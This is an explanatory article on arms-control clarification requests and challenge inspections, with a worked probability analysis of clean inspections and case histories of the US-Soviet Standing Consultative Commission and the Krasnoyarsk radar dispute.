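# Clarification Procedures and Challenge Inspections for Suspected Treaty Violations

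## What clarification procedures and challenge inspections are

Most arms control treaties include procedures for when one party suspects another of breaking the rules. The suspecting state can ask questions, call a meeting or demand that inspectors visit a particular place, all before anyone has established a violation. A clarification request is a formal question about the suspected violation, usually with a deadline for the answer. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a place the suspecting state names.

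Suppose two states belong to a treaty that bans a type of weapon and requires each of them to report every factory able to make it. One state's satellite photographs a long, windowless building in the other, with a double fence and a new power line. The second state has not reported the building. It could be a weapons plant, a vaccine factory, or a military depot that has nothing to do with the treaty. Allan Krass (1985), writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued that such pictures are useful at best for identifying suspicious activity, and that deciding what they mean is far more subjective and depends on the political atmosphere of the moment.

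The suspecting government could go straight to sanctions or leave the treaty. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, treat withdrawal as a last resort. If the building turns out to make vaccines, a government that withdrew has given up a working treaty over a mistaken suspicion.

The satellite is one of a state's "national technical means", the treaty term for the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state itself uses to monitor a treaty. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament research institute, says diplomats also use the phrase as a euphemism for everything their intelligence services know. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) points out that an accusing government may be unable to show its best evidence without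 revealing how it got it, and that other governments may not trust what it does show.

### From a private question to an inspection

In treaties with many members, a compliance question normally moves through what UNIDIR calls "steps of increasing political seriousness". Treaties differ in the details and few use every step, but the usual order is roughly as follows.

Clarification starts privately, with an ambassador asking the other government what a suspect building is. If a factory's owner forgot to report it, the government can correct its list without admitting the mistake in public. Chalmers and Wingo, who compared consultation under three treaties, conclude that states find it easier to build confidence in private than to resolve concerns in public. But the other government can leave a private question unanswered for months.

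A state that receives a clarification request must answer by a deadline. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the state ten days and requires it to explain how its information resolves the doubt, so a denial alone is not enough. The deadline is 48 hours under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force. It is also 48 hours for questions about unusual troop activity under the Vienna Document, a set of European rules on military openness. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area* (European Leadership Network, 2016) reproduces the Vienna Document rule in its annex. Some treaties also let the suspecting state send its question through the treaty's governing body, which makes it harder to avoid answering or to keep the dispute quiet.

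If the written answer does not settle the question, the parties meet. Two-party treaties often set up a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties discuss compliance questions in private. The United States and the Soviet Union had one called the Standing Consultative Commission. According to Podvig and Woolf, most questions raised in such commissions are technical, and an explanation or a small change of procedure resolves them. But each side does its own analysis and there is no outside judge, so the commission can deadlock if the two sides disagree. Treaties with many members usually refer compliance questions to a council of governments, which can vote.

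The suspected state may then invite experts to inspect, which lets it show good faith without conceding that anyone had a right to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly allows any two parties to arrange inspections by mutual consent. An invited inspection is weaker evidence than it may appear because the host can choose the day and the rooms, but it can still be a cheap way to settle an innocent misunderstanding.

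The suspected state normally has no right to refuse a challenge inspection that the treaty's governing body has allowed. UNIDIR notes that other parties may treat a refusal as a violation in itself or as an implicit admission of guilt. Inspectors report what they found and how much access they got, and governments decide whether the facts amount to a violation.

The next step is to refer the matter to a political body, either the conference of all the treaty's parties or the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. At that stage, other states are deciding what they are prepared to do about the building, no longer trying to establish what it is.

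Negotiators of the test-ban treaty disagreed about whether a state must take these steps in order. Chalmers and Wingo report that some wanted clarification to come before any inspection "as a rule", while others feared that the physical traces of an explosion would fade during the discussions. Under the compromise, states should make "every effort" at clarification first "whenever possible", and a state that asks for an inspection must either report the results of its questions or explain why it asked none. Because nobody has defined "every effort", a suspected state can argue that the accuser moved too soon, and the accuser can reply that the evidence would have been lost if it had waited.

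### Who can stop an inspection

A treaty with many members needs some check on inspection demands, usually a vote in its governing body. With an approving vote, the inspection goes ahead only if enough members vote for it, while with a blocking vote, it goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. UNIDIR calls these "green light" and "red light" procedures.

The two rules treat abstention in opposite ways. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes from a council of 51, so 22 members can prevent it by abstaining or staying away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, so a member that abstains makes the inspection more likely. Many governments would prefer not to take sides in a quarrel between two powerful neighbours, and for them this difference probably matters more than the exact number of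 votes.

### Routine inspection and inspection on suspicion

Most inspections under arms control treaties involve no accusation. Inspectors visit a declared site (one that a state has reported under the treaty) and check that what is there matches the report. They may come on a schedule or at short notice. Every party with such sites can expect these visits, so receiving one does not embarrass the host.

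Routine inspectors work from a list of declared sites, so however thorough they are, they will never visit an unexplained building that is missing from the list. A government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it at an undeclared site. A challenge inspection can reach such sites because the accuser chooses where the inspectors go.

That also makes a challenge inspection much harder to carry out. It implies that a violation has or may have occurred, which is why UNIDIR describes it as the most contentious type. The notice period, the time between telling a state that it will receive inspectors and their entry to the site, should be very short so that nobody can remove evidence. In practice, the wait is likely to be longer than for a short-notice routine visit, because a council may have to consider the request, the team has to travel and unpack its equipment, and an offended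 host can dispute every clause.

A government could also abuse the process by demanding an inspection to embarrass a rival, or to see a base that interests it for other reasons. Some treaties discourage this by letting the council charge the cost of an unjustified inspection to the state that asked for it, and an accuser knows that it may be challenged in return. Many treaties also provide for managed access, a set of rules that lets an inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the treaty while still answering the inspectors' question. The host might cover a machine with a cloth, or offer inspectors a measurement instead of letting them look. These measures protect legitimate secrets, but a dishonest host can also use them to hide a violation.

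A limit on AI training would raise the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite images could help find an undeclared data center, but would be most useful together with inspections of suspect sites. The same computers can do permitted and forbidden work, and access to them can expose commercial and military secrets. These difficulties are part of the background to Daley's call, in *Proving the Negative* (2026), for "a rapid challenge process".

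### Two mistakes, and what a clean inspection is worth

A procedure for settling doubts about compliance can wrongly clear a violator or wrongly accuse a compliant state, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, analyzes this trade-off for a treaty that limits the size of underground nuclear tests. Because instruments measure each explosion imprecisely, the monitoring state has to choose a reading above which it will protest. Lowering this threshold catches more violations but also leads to more protests against lawful tests. Better instruments ease the trade-off, but the state must still choose a threshold.

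A verification system's chance of catching violations means little on its own. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, observes that a government could catch every violation by alleging one on any evidence, however weak, but the treaty would then collapse.

Inspections that find nothing are harder to interpret than they seem. Suppose the suspecting government thinks there is a 50% chance that the unexplained building is a weapons plant. If it is, inspectors have a 60% chance of finding proof, because the host has had time to move things and some rooms stay closed. If it isn't, they never wrongly report a violation. After an inspection that finds nothing, the government should still think there is about a 29% chance that the building is a weapons plant.

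Imagine 100 buildings like this one. Fifty are weapons plants, and the inspectors expose 30 of them, which leaves 20 that pass. The 50 innocent buildings pass as well. Of the 70 that pass, 20 are weapons plants, or about 29%. In general, if *p* is the suspicion beforehand and *d* the chance of finding a real violation, the suspicion after a clean inspection, with no false alarms, is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

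The inspection has reduced the suspicion but not removed it. The size of the reduction depends heavily on *d*. If the inspectors had a 90% chance of finding the plant, a clean result would have cut the suspicion from 50% to 9%. With a 10% chance, it would have fallen only to 47%, making the inspection almost worthless as evidence. Delays and restricted access lower *d*, so a clean report does less to reduce suspicion of a host that insists on them, even for honest reasons. A second visit could lower the 29% to about 14%, but only if its chance of success were independent of the first. If both teams missed the same hidden basement for the same reason, the second report would add very little.

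The starting suspicion matters too. A government whose suspicion began at 80% would still be at 62% after the same inspection, while one that began at 20% would drop to 9%. O'Neill stresses that neither is irrational, because people with different prior beliefs should reach different conclusions from the same evidence. An inspection meant to settle a dispute can therefore satisfy most of a council but leave the accuser, who was more suspicious to begin with, unconvinced.

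A poor inspection can give false reassurance. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) used the term "feel-good verification" for arrangements that have almost no chance of detecting a violation but persuade observers that somebody has dealt with the problem. UNIDIR warns of a related danger, which it considers relatively rare, that a violator will use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". The arithmetic above gives some protection against both, provided governments consider what the inspectors could have found before interpreting what they found.

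In O'Neill's account, whether a government should accuse another state depends on both the probability of a violation and the value the government places on each of four outcomes: accusing or staying silent, when the other state has violated or complied. It should accuse when the expected harm of staying silent exceeds that of accusing. If a false accusation would do three times as much harm as a missed violation, the government should wait until the probability of a violation exceeds 75%. At the 29% probability that remains after the inspection, accusing makes sense only if the government thinks a missed violation would be more than two and a half times as harmful as a false accusation. Some governments would think so if the weapon could decide a war.

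## The Standing Consultative Commission, 1972 to 1979

On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles. Each country could defend two areas, reduced to one in 1974. The ceiling for each area was 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outward, a rule central to the later dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped those on submarines. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study of the agreements,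 puts the freeze at about 1,618 Soviet and 1,054 American ICBM launchers.

Neither agreement allowed inspections. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and radars, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. When a side had doubts about what it detected, it could take them to the Standing Consultative Commission.

### What Article XIII allowed

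The commission's charter was Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, which the Interim Agreement also adopted. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a closed hearing, reprints the article and the commission's rules.

Clause (a) covered questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase allowed a government to ask about a new silo without alleging a violation, even when its own lawyers doubted that any rule applied.

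Under clause (b), the parties would provide "on a voluntary basis" whatever information either thought necessary for confidence. Either government could say what information it needed, but the other had no duty to provide it and no deadline for answering.

Clause (c) dealt with "unintended interference" with national technical means. Another article already banned deliberate interference, so this wording let a government complain about a blinded satellite as a possible accident.

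Clause (e) made the commission responsible for agreeing on procedures and dates for dismantling surplus weapons, which took up much of its first year. Secretary of State Kissinger and Foreign Minister Gromyko signed the results in July 1974. Sidney Graybeal, the first regular US commissioner, told the senators that the aim was to dismantle launchers so thoroughly that restoring one would take at least as long as building a new one. Such detailed rules also created new ways to fail to comply, and some of the later disputes were about the procedures rather than the treaties themselves.

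The remaining clauses let the parties discuss changes in the strategic situation (d), amendments (f) and further arms limits (g), which on paper made the commission a permanent negotiating forum. But *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool* (1985), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found that neither side had chosen to use the commission to negotiate or amend agreements.

### How the commission worked

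Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy, and whatever advisers it wanted. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), an official fact sheet, lists eight sessions between May 1973 and May 1976, lasting from just over two weeks to eleven weeks. The commissioners took turns presiding, told each other in advance, where possible, what they meant to raise, and could exchange messages between sessions. Press announcements gave little more than the dates and places of meetings. Paragraph 8 of the regulations kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

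The commission held no votes. In his thesis chapter *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, Everard stresses that the commission could neither judge which party was at fault nor order a remedy. He writes that Soviet delegates arrived with their statements already drafted, reported the American reply to Moscow and delivered Moscow's response. He thinks the commission was, for them, more a channel for communication than a negotiation.

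Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that compliance questions took only a small fraction of the commission's time. The Soviets made sure that the two sides' complaints got about equal attention. If Soviet activities became too prominent on the agenda, Moscow would find something for the Americans to defend. Graybeal called this keeping "the scorecard even". The number of complaints each side made is therefore a poor guide to how worried each government was.

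### From the analysts to Geneva

American concerns about compliance went through several levels of review before the United States raised them with Soviet officials. A Defense Department paper described the process, and in January 1976 a White House aide passed on President Ford's comments on the paper (Connor, 1976, *SALT Compliance*). Intelligence analysts first compared what they had seen with the text of the agreements. If there seemed to be a problem, their findings went to a compliance working group, set up in early 1973, with members from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff. The group decided whether there was a compliance question. Important or disputed cases went up to a more senior committee, the Verification Panel, and some went on to the National Security Council. In every case the president decided whether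 to raise the matter, and whether to do so in the commission or through diplomatic channels. He also approved the US commissioner's instructions.

This procedure could prevent a mistaken accusation. In autumn 1975 an American early-warning satellite recorded intense events at several places in the Soviet Union, and officials wondered whether the Soviets were trying to blind it with lasers. Analysts concluded that the satellite had seen large fires from broken gas pipelines, and the United States never raised the matter as a compliance question. Not everyone accepted this explanation, and the Heritage Foundation cited a press report that the energy was 10 to 1,000 times that of a missile launch or a natural fire.

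A president who wanted to protect a treaty could use the same procedure to suppress a well-founded charge, and Buchheim could cite few fixed rules that would have prevented it. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a question should have some connection to an agreement, should not be trivial, and should not expose intelligence sources or waste intelligence resources. Beyond that, he thought the choice of which questions to raise was, and probably should be, "ad hoc". Graybeal said he knew of no case in which protecting sources had stopped the United States from raising and defending its position.

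### Fourteen questions

The fullest public account is a State Department report of July 1979, *Compliance with SALT I Agreements*, which the committee printed with its hearing. It lists eight questions raised by the United States and six by the Soviet Union, but gives the Soviet positions only in American paraphrase. The administration published it a month after signing SALT II, which it wanted the Senate to approve, so it had reason to present the commission favorably.

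*Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 newspaper article by Halsted, a former arms control agency official, gives the same count and adds that the commission resolved every question to both sides' satisfaction. The report does not fully support this claim. Some of the questions were settled in the separate SALT II negotiations, and at least two lapsed without any real agreement. Three of the fourteen show how much the outcomes varied.

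### The Soviet silos

The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting new land-based ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. In 1973 American analysts saw the Soviets building additional silos of a different design at their missile fields. Putting missiles in those silos would have clearly violated the agreement. President Nixon raised the matter with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, in Washington that June, and the two governments then exchanged diplomatic notes. The Soviets answered that the silos were launch control facilities, protected posts for directing the launch of missiles from other silos.

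The Soviet answer that the silos were control posts proved little by itself, because a government hiding missiles would have said the same. Some officials in Washington had already guessed that the silos were control posts but could not confirm it. Through 1973 and 1974 they watched the Soviets start more of these silos near older control facilities, as the explanation would predict, and gradually concluded that it was probably true. They also realized that they had been wrong to count all of the roughly 90 silos under construction when the agreement was signed as missile launchers, since some of those were probably control posts too.

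American concern then shifted from the silos' current purpose to whether the Soviets might later convert them to launch missiles. In the paper that Connor forwarded, the Defense Department estimated that the Soviets would have about 150 of these silos if they built them for their whole ICBM force. The United States raised this with the commission at a special session in January and February 1975. The Soviets repeated that the silos could not launch missiles. A year later the question was still open, because analysts had found no feature that ruled out conversion and the Soviets had not agreed to a visible design change that would.

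In early 1977, after more discussion and another review of the intelligence, the United States accepted the explanation that the silos were being used as control facilities and closed the case. The State Department did not claim that the silos could no longer be converted, and the United States planned to keep monitoring them.

The Heritage Foundation found it implausible that Moscow would risk putting 150 illegal missiles where satellites could see them, but it wanted to know whether the Soviets had dismantled their old control posts. Senator Gordon Humphrey was harsher. In a passage Everard quotes, he dated the first silos to 1970 and complained that the United States had needed seven years to do "nothing more than accepting the Soviet position". Everard replies that Washington questioned the additional silos within three to six months of detecting them, and that the commission held only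 eight routine meetings in the next four years. Humphrey's count also starts two years before the agreement existed. Still, four years was a long time to leave the question open, because the Soviets could have filled the silos in that time if they had been built for missiles.

### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviets had a similar complaint about American silos. Since 1962 the United States had put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over its Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather out during construction. In 1973, according to the State Department, crews strengthening the silos began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

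Satellites could not see through the shelters that the Americans put over construction work. The Soviets complained through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the commission in January 1975 that the shelters broke the ban on deliberate concealment. The Americans answered that the shelters were there to let concrete cure and to give welders suitable working conditions, not to hide anything. The agreement also exempted "current construction" practices from the ban, but the new shelters were nearly four times the size of the largest old ones.

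The Americans may well not have meant to hide anything, but the Soviets still could not tell what was happening in the silo. In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, while insisting that it had always complied. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still interfered with verification. In November 1978 they raised the matter again in the SALT II talks, where it had become more serious because the new treaty would treat missiles with one warhead differently from missiles with several. The Soviets said the shelters made it harder to tell which kind of Minuteman a silo was equipped for. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. The two sides then agreed in SALT II not to put shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification.

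Graybeal considered this the only real and legitimate compliance concern the Soviets had raised. It took about six years to settle. The last step came when the Americans wanted something else from the same negotiation.

### The air defense radar

The ABM Treaty would have had little effect if either country could turn its air defenses into missile defenses, so Article VI banned giving air defense radars the ability to counter long-range missiles and testing them "in an ABM mode". The negotiators did not agree on a definition of that phrase. In April 1972 the United States announced its own interpretation, which would count a radar as tested in this way if, for example, it took measurements of a target vehicle re-entering the atmosphere. It exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation (measuring a test).

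In 1973 American sensors began picking up a signal during Soviet missile tests that resembled the radar of the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile system. In April 1974 analysts linked the signal to missiles in flight and re-entering the atmosphere. By early 1975 they were reasonably confident that it came from the SA-5 radar and that the radar was tracking the missiles. The United States raised the question in the commission in February 1975, late in the special session, and asked for an answer at the next session.

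The signals stopped that month. When the commission met again in the spring, the Soviets said that they had tested no air defense radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for instrumentation. This was close to the exception in the American statement. Graybeal later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the statement "may have hurt us". The United States replied that it assumed both sides now agreed that an operational air defense radar should not track strategic missiles, and that it was willing to close the matter. The Soviets said the issue was settled.

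The United States never established what the tests were for. The Defense Department paper called the radar activity the "one debatable exception" to the finding that the Soviets had committed no clear violation. It noted that the Soviets had other radars for measuring tests, and that the sudden halt supported the view that the activity was at least a way around the treaty. The State Department added that a working missile defense would have needed extensive and visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system, which nobody had seen. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviets had carried out more than a dozen tests before the American complaint, enough to collect the data they wanted. If so, the Soviets gave up tests they no longer needed, and the public record does not rule this out.

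The dispute produced a better rule. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978), dated November 1, defined testing in an ABM mode separately for interceptors, launchers and radars. For radars, the definition included tracking a strategic missile while guiding an interceptor toward it. The parties also agreed not to use air defense radars at ABM test ranges to measure strategic missiles in flight, even for instrumentation, which closed the gap the Soviets had relied on. And they agreed not to test air defense and missile defense equipment at the same range at the same time. A further understanding from the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) committed each side not to fire strategic missiles toward such a range, or interceptors from it, while air defense equipment there was operating.

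### What ended each dispute

Of the fourteen questions, five ended after a change of conduct, four after an explanation, and three with new or clearer terms. Two ended without any of these outcomes. The radar case fits both the first and third groups, because the tests stopped and the text changed well afterward.

| Question | Raised by | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Late dismantling of old ICBM launchers | US | Soviets admitted the delay and resumed work |
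| Net over an ICBM test silo | US | Soviets removed it but denied that the rule applied |
| Growing concealment of weapons programs | US | Some practices stopped and the growth ended |
| Air defense radar at missile tests | US | Tests stopped; a new rule followed in 1978 |
| Shelters over Minuteman silos | USSR | US shrank them, then stopped using them |
| New silos at missile fields | US | US accepted that they were control posts |
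| Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | USSR | US explained its purpose |
| Dismantled radar site in Montana | USSR | US showed before-and-after photographs |
| Early-warning radars in US territory | USSR | Soviets "took note" of the US explanation |
| ABM radar on Kamchatka | US | Both sides recognized Kamchatka as a test range |
| Size of the SS-19 missile | US | SALT II set a limit for "light" missiles |
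| Old Atlas and Titan launchers | USSR | SALT II exempted them |
| Inaccurate report on ABM test launchers | US | US put its objection on record |
| Leaks about the commission's work | USSR | Soviets stopped raising it formally after March 1978 |

Only one of the five changes of conduct came with an admission. The Soviets could put more missiles on submarines if they dismantled older launchers. Once a new submarine left for sea trials, they had four months to finish dismantling the launchers it replaced. By early 1976 they should have dismantled 51 launchers, but had not finished work on 41 of them. They acknowledged this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by June 1, and agreed to send no more such submarines on sea trials until then.

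The State Department wrote that they met both conditions. But according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*, analysts could count at least 39 of the 67 launchers due by early October 1976 as fully dismantled. At sites with another 20, the work was essentially complete but equipment remained. It is hard to see how all 51 could have met the full procedures by June. The State Department answered that the launchers could not fire missiles or return to service quickly, which was the purpose of the rule. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the treaty, the CIA's witness said he was not a lawyer. Graybeal said the procedures were legally binding and that this was the only violation he knew of.

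The SS-19 was a different problem because the Soviets had never agreed to the limit the Americans accused them of ignoring. The Interim Agreement barred the conversion of launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the Soviets had refused to define "heavy". The United States issued a unilateral statement saying it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The SS-19 was about 50% larger than the missile it replaced. Washington complained in the commission in early 1975, then moved the subject to the SALT II talks. Graybeal told the senators that pursuing it in two forums risked having to "buy the same horse twice". The Senate never approved SALT II, so the definition those talks produced never became binding law.

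### Excuses and secrecy

Critics thought this record showed a government explaining away Soviet cheating. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, accused the Soviets in Reader's Digest of flagrant violations. The Heritage Foundation argued that too much attention to legal detail hid the larger pattern of the Soviets exploiting every loophole that suited them. Halsted quotes Caspar Weinberger, one of Laird's successors, who in 1985 called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

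Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Laird had "stretched the facts considerably". The SS-19 had violated only an American statement, and he said such statements did not bind the Soviets and their silence did not mean consent. He expected Moscow to press an agreement to its limits and considered the "spirit" of an agreement an American invention. The Senate Intelligence Committee took a similar position in 1979. It expected the Soviets to exploit any ambiguity in SALT II and continue nearly all their concealment, but it judged the commission a valuable forum for resolving compliance issues.

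This is a fair answer to the charge that the commission excused violations of the text, since nobody could show a violation in most of the eight American complaints. It is a weaker answer to the Heritage complaint about loopholes, because the commission could discuss only the agreed text and could not fix poor wording unless both governments wanted to improve it.

The commission's secrecy made the argument harder to settle, but Buchheim thought it had contributed substantially to the commission's success. He said that people even used the word "cheating" in its meetings, and that the Soviets would tolerate almost any form of address in private, but not "out in the street". Graybeal added that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders decided that the agreements were "coming unglued".

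Muskie said the drawback was that the public heard specific charges in the press and a general assurance from the president that everything was in order, and people were more inclined to believe the specific charges. The Defense Department had said much the same three years earlier, in the paper that Connor forwarded. It wrote that restricting the facts to a few officials "may have contributed to rumors" and had perhaps been "somewhat self-defeating".

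Buchheim said that six congressional committees received a record of any understanding the commission reached. Senator John Glenn asked about concerns that officials had considered and decided not to raise. The committees did not receive minutes of the meetings where officials discussed those choices, although the intelligence committee saw monitoring reports. Glenn feared that an administration that had campaigned hard for SALT II would be slow to report a violation of it. Graybeal thought the opposite, because an unresolved doubt would undermine the agreement. This was sensible advice to a president, but it gave Congress no way to check whether a president had followed it.

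Graybeal was less strict about secrecy than paragraph 8 suggests. He said the negotiating record made clear that neither commissioner could veto a US government decision to publish. He wanted privacy while a question was under discussion, but thought the results deserved "a second look" for release. The Soviets were less open to publication, and objected in the commission in March 1978, a month after Washington published its first compliance report.

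## Two disputes the commissions did not settle: the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

In 1983 the Standing Consultative Commission took up a dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which it never settled. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that the radar was illegal and agreed to tear it down. Thirty years after that dispute began, the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and a different commission failed to settle the matter. Russia has always denied the charge, and the treaty that banned such missiles ended in 2019.

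### A radar in the wrong place

Missile defense requires large radars to track incoming missiles and guide interceptors. These radars take years to build, so the negotiators of the ABM Treaty counted on their construction to reveal preparations for a nationwide defense. But similar radars can also provide early warning of an attack, which the treaty allowed. Article VI separated the two purposes by requiring new early-warning radars to be on a country's borders, facing outward. Podvig and Woolf explain that a radar in that position cannot track missiles over the country or guide interceptors toward them.

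An agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed large radars elsewhere if their purpose was to track objects in space or to monitor compliance. The statement gave no test for distinguishing these radars from early-warning radars.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Work had begun several years earlier, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, blamed cloud and the long Arctic night for the late discovery. The radar stood more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, President Reagan's instructions for a 1988 review of the ABM Treaty.

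The United States asked for a special session of the commission in 1983, but the Soviets refused, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*. The two commissioners did discuss the radar that year, and their exchange is public because someone leaked a secret American report. Gertz (1985) wrote in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* that General Richard Ellis, the US commissioner, called the radar a violation and asked the Soviets to stop work until the two sides had resolved the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space, including Soviet manned spacecraft in flight and landing.

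Ellis replied that a radar in that place, pointing that way, could not see those spacecraft being launched, entering orbit or landing. It also closely resembled radars the Soviets had described as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. According to the 1988 instructions, its beam was best suited to searching the horizon, where missiles first appear, and other Soviet radars were better at tracking satellites.

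This was a strong case that the radar was illegal, but it did not show why the Soviets had put it there. A radar on the northeastern border would have given about six more minutes' warning of an attack. Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1988) includes a letter in which twenty senators argue that the Soviets would have given up those minutes only to help guide interceptors. Podvig and Woolf think that the builders chose the site for convenience and that the radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors. An administration official told the Los Angeles Times that a legal site on the border would have cost somewhat more, so the Soviets may have damaged a treaty they valued in order to save money on construction.

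### How Washington chose its complaints in 1985

By 1985 the two sides were repeating themselves. The Soviets argued that nobody could call the radar a violation before it started working, and said that halting or dismantling it was "out of the question". Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the problem was violations, while the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities.

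The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a secret paper the agency later declassified, describes how officials prepared for the commission's session that began that October. An interdepartmental committee listed each issue, the possible approaches and which agency favored which. Reagan's national security adviser was then to settle the disagreements with the president. The paper does not record the president's decisions. In a covering note, a CIA official described the executive branch as "highly fractured" over its plans for the commission.

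The agencies disagreed about whether to raise seven of the issues. The office of the secretary of defense wanted to raise six of them, the Joint Chiefs of Staff three and the State Department two. The arms control agency and Ellis, who would have to present the issues, each wanted to raise only one, but chose different ones.

Some of these disagreements were about evidence. Earlier that year the United States had complained that the Soviets were building more Backfire bombers than their promised limit of 30 a year. New analysis put current production at about 28, so most agencies wanted to drop the subject, although they still believed that production had been too high in earlier years. The defense secretary's office wanted to keep raising it, arguing that the bomber could reach the United States.

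In another case, Reagan had found that a new Soviet submarine missile technically violated the unratified SALT II treaty, which both governments said they were observing. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs, the arms control agency, the CIA director and Ellis all advised against raising the violation because doing so could expose intelligence sources. Washington had already kept quiet about the missile at the two previous sessions. In 1979, Graybeal had known of no case in which the United States kept quiet to protect sources.

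Even when the Americans raised an issue, they often withheld the details. They had complained that the Soviets reloaded missile defense launchers suspiciously quickly in 1983. The Soviet commissioner said the complaint was unclear, since it could refer to a reload after an hour, a day or a year. The defense secretary's office wanted to give him a date, but the CIA director objected that the Soviets' own test staff must already know it. The Soviets also asked which channels of missile test data the United States needed them to leave uncoded. The Americans would not tell them, presumably because the answer would have revealed what the United States could intercept. The Soviets may have been pretending not to understand, but withholding the details made it easy for them not to answer.

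The radar presented no such difficulty, because both governments knew where it was, and every agency agreed to raise it. The agencies also agreed to largely repeat what the delegation had said at the previous session. The delegation would restate Reagan's finding, demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar, and avoid detailed discussion of its supposed role in space. It would not renew an earlier offer of talks between experts. If the Soviets had nothing significant to add, Ellis could end the discussion for that session. The US government considered the facts settled, with some justification, but this left the commission almost nothing to do except record the disagreement.

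### From denial to demolition

Some Soviet officials privately agreed with the Americans. Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note on December 24, 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because it faced inward. He also noted that the Americans were disputing the Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking objects in space. George Washington University later published the note.

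In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the site. Zimmerman writes in *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* that they spent almost four hours there with staff who included a physicist and an engineer. Podvig and Woolf report that the visitors found that the radar's position and direction conflicted with the treaty, largely agreed that it would be unsuitable for guiding interceptors, and doubted that it was much use for watching space. These findings undermined both the Soviet excuse and the most alarming American theory. A State Department spokesman welcomed the visit, but told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that such tours were "no substitute for effective verification". The Soviets stopped construction the next month.

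The United States wanted the radar dismantled. It considered a halt in construction insufficient because the Soviets could finish the radar later, with less warning than the treaty was meant to provide. In July 1988 the Soviets offered to dismantle it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, noted that they no longer mentioned their earlier condition that the Americans scrap radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The Soviets had long argued that modernizing those radars broke the treaty, and Podvig and Woolf think the complaint had some technical merit. Reagan's advisers, meanwhile, were divided over whether to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach, which would have allowed the United States to suspend the treaty.

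The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the treaty review that August describes private lunches in Geneva. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet diplomat, conceded to William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, that the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested limiting its beam so that it could only track objects in space, and letting American inspectors confirm the change. Later he proposed that the two countries run it together. Burns refused both ideas. Karpov said he had no authority to agree to demolition, that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it, and that if Moscow gave way, the Americans should not "rub its nose in it". Burns had instructions to avoid technical discussion and to argue that the commission did not need a second session that year. The review ended without agreement.

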